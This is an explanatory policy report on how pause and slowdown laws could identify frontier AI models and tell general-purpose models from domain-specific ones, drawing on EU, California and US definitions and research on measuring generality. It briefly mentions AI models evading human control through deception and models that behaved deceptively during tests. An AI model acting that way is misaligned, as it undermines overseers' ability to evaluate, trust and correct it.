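# Identifying frontier AI models for pause and slowdown policies: general and domain-specific models

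## What a pause or slowdown law has to identify

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program whose behaviour is learned from data, not written by hand as rules. Proposals to pause or slow AI development concern a small fraction of these programs, called "frontier" models, which are roughly the general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. A law based on such a proposal has to specify which models or companies it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, points out that nobody can obey or enforce a rule without some way of telling whether a product is covered. Where the scope is unclear, some companies do more than the law requires out of caution, others unintentionally do less, and both end up in litigation over who was covered.

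### From training run to release

Developers train a model by running a very large quantity of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and altering the parameters slightly at each step so that the output comes closer to a target. For a large language model, the target is at first the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, note that this simple objective produces surprisingly broad abilities. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

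The long first run produces a base model, which developers then adapt. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and usually narrower dataset. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it gains much of the larger one's ability. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University used both methods together. According to Anderljung and colleagues, the researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning Meta's model LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model.

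A developer can use a finished model internally before anyone outside the company has seen it. It can then release the model to the public as a chatbot, as an interface that other companies' software can call, or as a download of the parameters, in which case it cannot recall the copies. The model's abilities continue to change after release as customers fine-tune it, connect it to search engines and other tools, and find ways of prompting it that the developer had not thought of.

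A rule can apply at four points on this timeline. The earliest is before a training run starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes such a scheme, in which only developers who accept government oversight may train models with more than a certain amount of compute, and access to scarce advanced chips could depend on taking part. At this point the authorities can judge only the planned hardware, data and size of the run, and the identity of the company. Once the run is under way, they can also require tests of the partly trained model, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest more frequent checkpoints to allow this.

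The third point, before internal use, is easy to overlook. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies developing them, and finds hardly any governance of that stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces the gap to the practice in product law of starting duties when a product enters the market. Some frameworks cover only external deployment, while others exempt research and development without clearly separating it from everyday operational use. European Union (EU) law applies earlier. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites duties to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market, though it is debatable whether the Act covers a model used only by its developer.

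A pause that only bans release leaves a company free to train a more capable model and use it for its own research. Anderljung and colleagues observe that thieves can also steal an unreleased model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that a model can cause harm even if it has no outside users.

The last point is public release. By then testers have a complete model to examine, and a regulator can act on what they find.

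### General-purpose and domain-specific models

A general-purpose model can competently perform many distinct kinds of task. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, for example, can each translate a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry. A domain-specific model, or narrow model, serves one field or task. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the structures of proteins. A model that only generates music is also narrow, even if it does so very well. Legal texts often use a third term, foundation model, for a model that developers train on broad data so that people can adapt it to many uses.

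Fine-tuning can turn a general model into a specialist one, which blurs the boundary between the two. Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models from their definition of frontier AI, even where those models could be dangerous. They reason that someone who builds a model to optimise the toxicity of chemical compounds intends the harm or can foresee it, so more targeted laws are a better fit. But they do include a foundation model that someone could fine-tune to be severely dangerous in a single field. Two biology models with the same abilities might therefore be classified differently, depending on whether their developers started from a foundation model.

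### Stopping, slowing and reporting

A pause stops the training or release of covered models until some condition is met. A slowdown, or pacing rule, limits how fast covered developers advance without stopping them. For example, Anderljung and colleagues sketch a standard against large jumps in capability, which would cap the compute used to train each new model at some multiple of that used for the largest model already known to be safe. A transparency law does neither, so a company that complies with it can still train any model it chooses. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) describes two such laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents and publish risk assessments.

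Some policies combine these approaches. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to set their own limits on severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks within those limits. This amounts to a voluntary, conditional pause that each company administers itself.

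A pause on training raises a timing problem that a reporting duty mostly avoids. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, uses the term "determination time" for when a quantity first becomes measurable. A developer can estimate training compute before a run because it has to budget for it, but a model can be tested only once it exists, and its effects on society can be measured only once people are using it. If a statute forbade training any model able to help a novice make a pathogen, nobody could say for certain whether a planned run would break the law until the run had produced the model, and by then any violation would already have happened.

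A pause on training needs a measure that is available before the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any rule on development, and suggest looking at the planned data, algorithms and compute instead of the finished product. They acknowledge that no rigorous method can predict whether a planned model will be both broadly capable and dangerous. Experiments on small versions help to predict what a large one will do, but specific abilities sometimes improve abruptly with scale. A regulator therefore has to rely on a proxy for dangerous capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) accordingly treats compute thresholds as a useful way to identify potentially capable models at the training stage, but not as a substitute for rules on what happens afterwards. A pause on release can also use test results, because the model already exists by then.

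### Three ways of defining "frontier"

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) observes that frontier AI has no single agreed definition. It also records the view that the term is hype and draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Most definitions in use are based on how a model compares with its rivals, what danger it could pose, or how much compute went into it.

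The industry itself defines frontier models by comparing them with rivals. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model for membership purposes as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, all other models that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. The Seoul commitments set a higher bar, requiring a model to match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues include any model no more than a year behind the best.

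The main advantage of definitions like these is that they keep up with progress without amendment, but they are hard to use for a pause. They can only be applied to a finished model, and a model can stop counting as frontier because a competitor released a better one, even though its own capabilities haven't changed. A long pause would also change which models qualify. If no company released anything for a year, every widely used model would pass the Forum's twelve-month mark, and only the best of them would still count as frontier. These problems don't matter for the Forum's own purpose, which was to decide who could join.

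Anderljung and colleagues define the frontier by danger. A foundation model counts as frontier for them if it is highly capable and might be able to do things dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They give examples:

- letting a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon
- producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power
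- evading human control through deception

The definition uses the word "could" because many of the proposed precautions have to begin before anyone knows whether a model has such abilities. This definition ties the law to its purpose, but it also means that somebody must judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before deciding whether the law applies to it. For that reason, some of the paper's authors preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. The paper states that its definition is too imprecise for regulatory use.

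Laws have mostly used training compute as the test. It is a number that developers plan carefully and know early. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes it as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 shows why drafters use it anyway. The order defined the models it targeted by the danger they posed, in words close to those of Anderljung and colleagues. But companies needed a test they could apply at once to decide whether they had to report, so the order set an interim compute threshold.

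The three answers give different results for GPT-4 in 2023. It was a frontier model by rank, because it had overtaken the earlier leaders, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, on MMLU, a widely used benchmark. It was not one by danger, at least according to Anderljung and colleagues, who wrote that July that deployed foundation models did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks as they defined them. It was not one by compute either, if the threshold was the executive order's 10^26 FLOP, since even the most capable models of the following year had used half of that or less. A rule that paused "frontier models" would have stopped OpenAI from training another GPT-4 if it defined them by rank, but not if it defined them by danger or by that compute threshold.

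### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), defined its scope by comparison with a single model. Published on 22 March 2023, it has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The letter did not call for "a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from a race towards ever larger and less predictable models. It also endorsed OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, which would be a slowdown rather than a pause.

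Critics objected that the letter gave no measure of power. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, responded that most researchers regard the computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful a system is. A pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold", though the page gave no figure. The same page describes the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test from whether they are more powerful. With better data and algorithms, a company might train a smaller model that outperforms GPT-4, which the letter's wording would cover but "larger than GPT-4" would not.

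The vagueness did little harm in an appeal to what the institute called a very small pool of actors, because those companies knew who they were. A statute with the same wording would have left every other developer unsure whether it applied to them. A fixed reference point also goes out of date quickly. By June 2025, at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Sexton cites.

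### Covering too much and covering too little

Any threshold will misclassify some models, because risk varies by degree and a threshold sorts models into only two groups. It can cover models that pose little risk (over-coverage) or miss models that pose serious risk (under-coverage).

Drafters can guard more against under-coverage or over-coverage, sometimes by changing a single conjunction. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* shows this with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model if it exceeded a compute threshold *or* if its compute was large enough that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model that did. The "or" guarded against under-coverage as training methods improved. The final version dropped the performance test and covered an original model only if it exceeded the compute threshold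 *and* cost more than $100 million to train. The "and" guarded against over-coverage, but it would have excluded models that became cheap to train as chip prices fell.

When a law only requires the companies it covers to file a report, covering a company needlessly or missing one does fairly little harm. A company covered needlessly has paperwork to do, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that companies already produce much of the information for their own use. If the law misses a company, the regulator lacks a document, and the legislature can widen the scope later.

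If a pause wrongly covers a model, its developer and everyone who would have used it lose the model for as long as the pause lasts. Unclear wording also does more harm in a pause law than in a reporting law. A cautious company that over-complies with a reporting law files an extra form, but under a pause it shelves a project the law was never meant to cover. Anderljung and colleagues expect any definition to cover too much, because so little can be predicted about a new model. They therefore want broad and clear exemptions, fixed in advance, for models with no reasonable probability of being dangerous. They were writing about safety standards and licences, and the case for such exemptions is stronger when covered developers would have to stop work.

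Under-coverage lets a developer outside the definition keep training while its covered rivals pause, which gives it the lead. If its model then causes a catastrophe, amending the law afterward is too late. Anderljung and colleagues want to regulate development where the harm would be too serious to rely on remedies after the fact.

The threat of a halt also gives companies more reason to avoid being covered. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques, from work by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capability below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model answers. A company could also move to another country or decide that the law does not apply to it. The California report warns that widespread "null compliance", in which firms conclude that they have nothing to do,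 can follow when companies alone determine whether they are in scope. It cites an earlier New York rule on AI as an example. Because a pause would require firms to stop building, which the New York rule did not, someone other than the developer would need to be able to check whether a model is covered.

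## Deciding whether a model is general or domain-specific

A pause that applies only to general-purpose models needs a test of generality that developers and regulators will apply in the same way. Most governments have not written one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where vague wording does little harm. The best-known legal wordings come from the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and Executive Order 14110, which the US government revoked in January 2025.

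### The legal wording

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63), which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reproduce. The definition has six parts:

- The model may have learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data itself, such as the next word, without human labels. The Act introduces this with "including where", so it is only an example, and a general model trained some other way still counts.
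- The model must show "significant generality". The Act sets no measure, but Recital 98, part of its explanatory preamble, treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if they learned in this way from a large amount of data.
- It must be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act leaves open how well, how many, and what makes two tasks distinct.
- The way the developer markets the model makes no difference. A download, a programming interface and a chatbot all count.
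- Other companies must be able to build the model into a variety of products.
- Models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release fall outside the definition. This suits a law about products, but a pause on training that copied the definition whole would exempt the models it was meant to stop.

The word "competently" has received little attention. In a 2026 collection of commentaries from Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues point out that the Commission has not explained how it interprets the word. They also question the underlying assumption that only competent models pose risks worth regulating, since incompetence is a common reason for regulating people.

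A loose definition of general-purpose AI can include narrow systems. In an earlier EU draft from 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed to cover any system whose provider meant it to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition or translation. This would have included a system that only transcribes speech. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, warned that the wording might also cover linear regression, a basic statistical method that fits a line to data. They cite a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups judged their products to be general-purpose under that draft, and another 13% could not tell.

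*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a foundation model as a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

The two laws require different evidence, because the EU definition depends on what a model can do, while California's depends partly on what the developer intended. A company facing a pause would therefore have a reason to write down a narrow purpose. California doesn't require competence, however, so a mediocre model qualifies if people can adapt it widely. Lenhart and colleagues trace the wording to the Stanford University researchers who coined "foundation model", whose definition required only broad data and adaptability. The condition about design probably came from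 the EU debate, since *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes a European Parliament definition with nearly the same three parts. Lenhart and colleagues expect disputes over all of these phrases. SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions of "frontier model" and the two categories of developer, but not of "foundation model", so the generality test has no scheduled review.

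Executive Order 14110 used a narrower definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a "dual-use foundation model" had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be usable "across a wide range of contexts". It would also generally use self-supervision. In addition, the model had to perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. A model with safeguards against misuse could still meet the definition. Generality was therefore necessary but not sufficient, and a harmless general model was not covered. In practice, nobody had to judge whether a model was general, because the order's interim compute threshold applied regardless of generality. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a separate, lower threshold.

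### The Commission's test, step by step

In July 2025 the European Commission published its guidelines on how it would apply Article 3(63). It considered a precise list of required tasks unfeasible, given how many things such models do. It had also looked at benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a law firm's summary of the draft, the EU's AI Office found them "too immature" to classify models reliably. The Commission chose a proxy that a company can check for itself:

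1. Estimate the model's training compute and see whether it exceeds 10^23 FLOP.
2. See whether the model can generate language, as text or as audio, or can turn text into images or video. Text includes computer code.
3. If both answers are yes, treat the model as general. If either is no, treat it as not general.
4. Compare that provisional answer with the words of the Act. A model that passed but handles only a narrow set of tasks is not general, and a model that failed but handles a wide range is.

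The compute threshold is a rough conversion of Recital 98's billion parameters. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with around a billion parameters and got values from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. One model in the sample falls below the threshold despite having 3.8 billion parameters, because it learned from 3.3 trillion tokens, while another with only 600 million parameters is above it because it learned from 36 trillion.

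Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) shows that the draft had set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models in its original sample were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the higher threshold and another 126 that might be. The test separates general models from narrow ones, but a pause would need a much higher threshold to identify the frontier models among the general ones.

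The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because no other kind of output supports such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video models usually do less, but includes those that generate from text prompts because people can ask them for almost any picture.

The guidelines then work through ten hypothetical models. A language model trained on broad text with 10^24 FLOP is likely to be general. One trained with 10^22 FLOP that cannot do many tasks is not. The remaining eight all use 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, and the Commission would exclude every one of them. Two fail the proxy because they produce no language, pictures or video of the relevant kind: a model for playing chess or video games, and a model of the weather or other physical systems. Six pass the proxy and drop out only at the fourth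 step:

- a model that transcribes speech
- a model that reads text aloud
- a model that increases the resolution of images
- a model that fills in missing parts of images
- a model that composes music from prompts and lyrics, which passes because sung words count as speech
- a model that generates sound effects, including some poor-quality speech

The proxy alone misclassifies six of the eight large specialist models, so classifying them correctly depends on terms the Act leaves undefined. The Commission also applies the proxy loosely. The criterion mentions text-to-image models, but the Commission counts the two image-repair models as meeting it because they generate images. Although both are ultimately classified as not general, it remains unclear which image models a developer should presume to be general.

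Each of the six exclusions requires that the model "can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks". Nobody can test that before the training run, so a regulator enforcing a pause on training would have to rely provisionally on the developer's account of what the model is for. Testing after training may not settle whether the model is narrow either. Lenhart and colleagues note that a firm may test its model too little, perhaps deliberately, and that some models have already behaved deceptively during tests.

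The guidelines do not bind developers or courts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the compute test "not an absolute rule", and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Six models put to the tests

The table applies the definitions to six models. Each is assumed to have been trained with 10^24 FLOP, as in the Commission's examples. That is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The Commission has given its view on the first three models. The other three results are inferred from the wording of the definitions and are less certain.

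| Model | Commission's proxy | EU: general-purpose? | California: foundation model? | Executive order: dual-use foundation model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Fails | No | No | No |
| Large speech transcriber | Passes | No | No | No |
| Weather model | Fails | No | No | No |
| Protein language model | Probably fails | Probably not | Probably not | Uncertain |
| Coding model | Passes | Probably | Probably | Only if large and dangerous |
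| General chat model sold for customer service | Passes | Yes | Yes | Only if large and dangerous |

A chess engine is easy to classify as domain-specific because it learns from a single kind of data and can only produce chess moves. More compute would make it better at chess but not more general, so compute alone cannot show whether a model is general.

The transcriber passes the proxy because it writes text, but it only turns speech into text. Its training data might well be "broad" in California's sense, since people talk about all sorts of subjects. It still falls outside SB 53, because all three conditions must hold and its developer did not design it for general output. It fits the executive order's phrase "a wide range of contexts", since courts, hospitals and phone companies can all use one, but the order excludes it because it has no dangerous ability. A drafter who wants to leave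 out tools like this one should count the tasks a model can do rather than the contexts where it can be used.

The weather model fails the proxy because its output is a numerical forecast. Its data may cover the whole planet and several decades, but they describe one subject. A developer could perhaps adapt it to forecast related things such as air pollution, but probably not to perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

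Protein language models are harder to classify. They learn from amino acid sequences written as strings of letters, much as a chat model learns from words. The Commission has published no example of one. Their output is text, but it is not language in the sense the Commission had in mind, since nobody can hold a conversation or explain a plan in amino acids. The guidelines' exclusion of models of "physical systems" also suggests that they are not general. The argument for calling them general is that biologists can use one such model to predict a protein's shape, estimate the effect of a mutation and design a new enzyme. None of the definitions includes a rule for deciding whether those are three distinct tasks or three parts of one, so the answer depends on how finely the reader divides biology. The term "broad data" in the executive order raised the same difficulty, which the drafters avoided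 by adding a separate compute rule for biological sequences.

A coding model passes the proxy because code counts as text, but it must also fit the Act's own wording. The European Commission's earlier *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* states that a model can be general even if its developer built or tuned it "to be particularly good at a specific task". Most large coding models take instructions in ordinary language and can explain, summarise and plan as well as program. There would be a good case for excluding a model that could only complete half-written lines of code, as with the transcriber. Under the executive order, the answer would depend on whether the model could find and exploit security flaws, or whether someone could easily modify it to do so.

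The customer-service model is general under the EU rules. According to the same Commission document, the Act's duties apply to the model regardless of its final use. If one company develops the model and another builds it into a customer-service product, the developer is responsible for the model and the second company is responsible for the product. The model should also count as general in California, because the developer trained it on broad data and designed it to produce general outputs before anyone chose a market for it.

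### Attempts to measure generality

These results depend on judgement, which several researchers have tried to replace with a number. Uuk and colleagues compared four ways of doing so. Uuk and co-author Gutierrez both worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had published its call for a pause a little over two months earlier.

The simplest option Uuk and colleagues discuss is to count tasks. Under one proposal, a system would be general if it could foreseeably do at least ten tasks on an official EU list. No such list exists, and the candidates vary widely in length. O*NET, a database of American occupations, contains 19,500 task statements and 300 broader "intermediate work activities". BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, contains 213 tasks. O*NET lists "recommending" and "advising on" economic policies as separate tasks, so a system could reach ten by doing one task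 that is listed under several names. Uuk and colleagues suggest that the EU's standards bodies could write the list, and that benchmarking authorities and experts on its AI Board could update it. During a pause, anyone editing the list would also be deciding which companies had to stop. Uuk and colleagues warn that developers would have an incentive to stay just under the chosen number.

Counting tasks also ignores how well a system performs them. A primitive autocomplete program can in principle write a whole report, but badly. Uuk and colleagues therefore consider scoring performance on each task, which requires choosing a pass mark as well as a list of tasks. They also consider adaptability, or how well a system picks up a new task from a few examples or a plain instruction. Large language models do this routinely, whereas a face-recognition system cannot do it at all. Their last option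 is emergence, the appearance of new abilities as developers scale a system up. Emergence explains why some models cannot be confined to a fixed set of tasks, but regulators cannot always identify it in advance, and a model with no observed emergent abilities may still be general.

In 2022, Gutierrez and colleagues defined a general-purpose system as one that can do or learn to do a range of distinct tasks, including some that nobody intentionally trained it for. This definition uses no numerical threshold, and it separates a chess engine from a chat model more clearly than any threshold would. Its weakness is that a regulator would need evidence of what the developer intended.

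The most detailed attempt so far comes from a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, measure underlying abilities instead of tasks. They start from a list of fourteen, which other researchers had derived from a standard theory of human intelligence, and keep four:

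- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The authors chose these themselves and concede that "a different selection may be defensible". The Commission has not adopted their method.

In the proposed procedure, an assessor first excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, whether in writing, in speech or through examples. The remaining models answer questions from a bank of more than 16,000. A language model has rated each question for how much of each ability it demands. A model's score for an ability is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The proposed calibration would set the levels against human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level-3 question. The assessor then combines the four ability scores into one and compares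 it with a threshold.

The method of combining scores matters when a model is much better at some things than others. If a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 1, its ordinary average is 4.0, but its harmonic mean, which penalises low scores heavily, is 2.5. Burden and colleagues found that the choice made little difference for the fifteen language models they examined, because each was about equally good at everything.

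The choice of threshold mattered far more. On the study's ordinary averages, eight of the fifteen models count as general at 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. The study favours a threshold of about 4.0 because it seems to match what users and experts regard as general. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, although that model's average in the study's table is 3.90. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.30 and would not count as general at any threshold tested, although it can translate, summarise and write code. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from a larger one made by the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 3.68.

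These figures suggest that the score measures how capable a model is more than how broad it is. Every model in the sample was a language model, so the study does not show that the score can tell a specialist from a generalist. The framework makes that distinction mainly through its initial exclusion of models that do not take open-ended instructions, which would rule out a chess engine or a weather model before any testing. This exclusion may be the most useful part of the framework for a pause, because a developer knows before training whether its model will take such instructions. It would not resolve whether the coding model or the customer-service model is general, because both take open-ended instructions.

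A model's generality score can depend heavily on which abilities are measured, even when two measures are built on the same theory of intelligence. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) bases half of the score on the average of a model's cognitive abilities and half on its sensorimotor ability, which involves perceiving and acting physically. A chat model with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability would get 0.5 out of 1. The same model would do extremely well on the scale used by Burden and colleagues, who leave out sensorimotor ability on the grounds that many demanding tasks do not need it.

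### Where the boundary gives way

Generality is a matter of degree. Some transcription models also translate, some translation models also summarise, and some summarisation models also answer questions about the text. These models fall between a pure transcription model and a chat model, and there is no obvious point in the series at which a domain-specific model becomes general. Lawmakers still have to set a threshold, and developers with models near it can change how those models are classified by adding or removing a feature.

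A narrow product can also contain a general model. Uuk and colleagues cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Players found that the right prompts could make the game do the other things GPT-3 could do. A pause based on the product's description would have treated it as entertainment software. Cryptographic checks, which Burden and colleagues mention, could restrict a model more firmly by tying it to one device or application. A regulator might reasonably treat such a model differently, but it would still have its other abilities if someone removed the checks or stole the parameters.

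Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, because a company might train a general model further on medical records and call the result a medical model. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model, so a developer cannot create a new, narrow model just by tuning an old one. If a different company does the tuning, it takes on the developer's duties only when the change is significant. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Spending 10^22 FLOP to adapt a model trained with 10^25 FLOP uses only a thousandth of the original compute, which is far below that threshold.

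The one-third rule determines who is responsible for the medical model, but it does not measure whether the model can still write software or discuss chemistry, which is what matters for deciding whether a pause should treat it as general. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) discusses a more direct approach, which is to compare the abilities of the original and modified models, or their answers to the same questions. A pause could use that comparison and treat a tuned model as general until its developer showed through tests that its other abilities were gone. Even then, the original model would still exist, and the exemption should not extend to training a new general model.

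Combined models are hard to classify for a different reason, because the definitions apply to one model at a time. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that EU law distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus other components such as a user interface. A developer could connect a transcriber, a translator, an image generator and a coding tool into a system that does many things, even though each model in it does only one. Lenhart and colleagues list ensembles of small models among those SB 53 would miss. The Commission's guidelines count the compute of all the contributing models when a developer merges their parameters into a single new model, but models that run separately and pass results to one another have not been merged.

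This gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a system that accepts any request needs a component to work out what the user wants and choose the right tool, and that component is usually a general language model. In guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, the European Commission observes that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model. A pause on training such models would therefore stop developers from training new coordinators, but they could keep connecting existing ones to better specialist models during the pause.

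## The argument for restricting general models first

A pause that covers general-purpose models but not domain-specific ones has to justify the difference. Its supporters mostly argue about order. If a government cannot restrict everything at once, it should begin with general models and either deal with narrow ones later or leave them to other laws. The argument has five premises:

1. People keep finding new uses for a general model after its developer has built it, so any list of its risks is incomplete.
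2. Ability that a model gains in one field carries over into others.
3. A single general model reaches many fields at once.
4. Only a few companies build the most capable general models.
5. Many narrow systems already answer to a regulator for their sector, such as medicines, cars or aviation.

If the claims about open-ended uses, carry-over and reach are right, a general model is more likely than a narrow one to have dangers that nobody checked for. A rule on general models would also be easier to enforce because few companies build them. Sector regulators oversee narrow systems, so adding those to the rule would be less urgent.

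### Who makes the argument

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI, argues mainly that lists of AI risks are incomplete. It contrasts AI with aviation, where engineers know how aircraft fail and can calculate the risk from past accidents. Advanced AI systems are new, opaque and changing quickly in many fields, so their failures may be "fundamentally unpredictable". Tests for dangerous abilities miss any failure that nobody has thought of. The paper therefore proposes capping training compute, which restricts a large model whatever its abilities. The cap would fall mostly on general models, because most very large training runs produce them, but it would also stop a very large weather model.

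In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge argues for regulating frontier training, partly because people often learn of a model's abilities only after training or even after release. He also argues that a regulator could concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies in the world, because no start-up or university can afford the hardware. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous amounts of compute. If better algorithms or training across many sites changed that, he writes, his proposals would be "much less motivating".

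Sector regulators already oversee some domain-specific AI, most clearly in medicine. In the United States, a company that sells software for finding tumours in scans generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. The EU's AI Act leaves AI in cars and aircraft mostly to the safety laws that already apply to those vehicles. Belfield adds the pharmaceutical, chemical and defence industries, where governments already license or inspect work that could be unsafe or misused. These regulators can test a product against its intended purpose, but they can't do this for a general model because its users decide what to use it for.

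However, sector regulators cover less than the argument needs. They mostly approve products, so they may never see a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research or that someone posts online for free download. A tool that searches for flaws in software may have no regulator, and some biological models fall into similar gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends reviewing what existing agencies can do, partly to find such gaps. The premise therefore supports postponing restrictions on a narrow system only where an existing agency could stop that system.

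### A worked example

Breadth could raise the chance that a model has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed. Suppose, for illustration, that a general model works in 20 fields and has a 2% chance of such an ability in each. If the fields are independent, the chance of at least one unnoticed danger is about 33% (1 − 0.98^20). If the fields are perfectly correlated, so that the model is dangerous in all of them or in none, the chance is only 2%.

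Real fields probably fall somewhere in between. One way to model that is to suppose a 1% chance that a shared cause makes all 20 fields dangerous, and otherwise a separate 1% chance that each field is dangerous.

| Relation between the fields | Chance of at least one unnoticed danger | Average number of dangerous fields if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 1.2 |
| Partly shared cause | 19% | 2.1 |
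| Perfectly correlated | 2% | 20 |

A narrow model with the same 2% risk in its only field has a 2% chance of an unnoticed danger. The general model is therefore much more likely to have one, unless its fields are perfectly correlated. In that case it is no more likely to have one, but the danger affects every field at once. The average number of dangerous fields per model is about 0.4 in every row, because correlation only changes whether the dangers occur separately or together.

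The example also shows a tension between two of the premises, carry-over and reach. If ability carries over strongly from one field to another, the fields are correlated, which reduces the chance of a surprise in at least one of them. The two premises therefore cannot both count at full strength. Correlation would also help testers, who would have to examine all 20 fields if they were independent but only one if they were perfectly correlated.

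The 2% is made up, so the example doesn't show that real general models have unnoticed dangerous abilities. It also treats every danger as equally bad and every field as equally likely to contain one. A narrow model built to design toxins could be far more likely to be dangerous than a chat model is in any single field. The chance of an unnoticed dangerous ability also depends on how thoroughly people test. If testing halved the risk in each field to 1%, the figure for independent fields would fall from 33% to 18%.

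### Narrow training that changed a model's behaviour broadly

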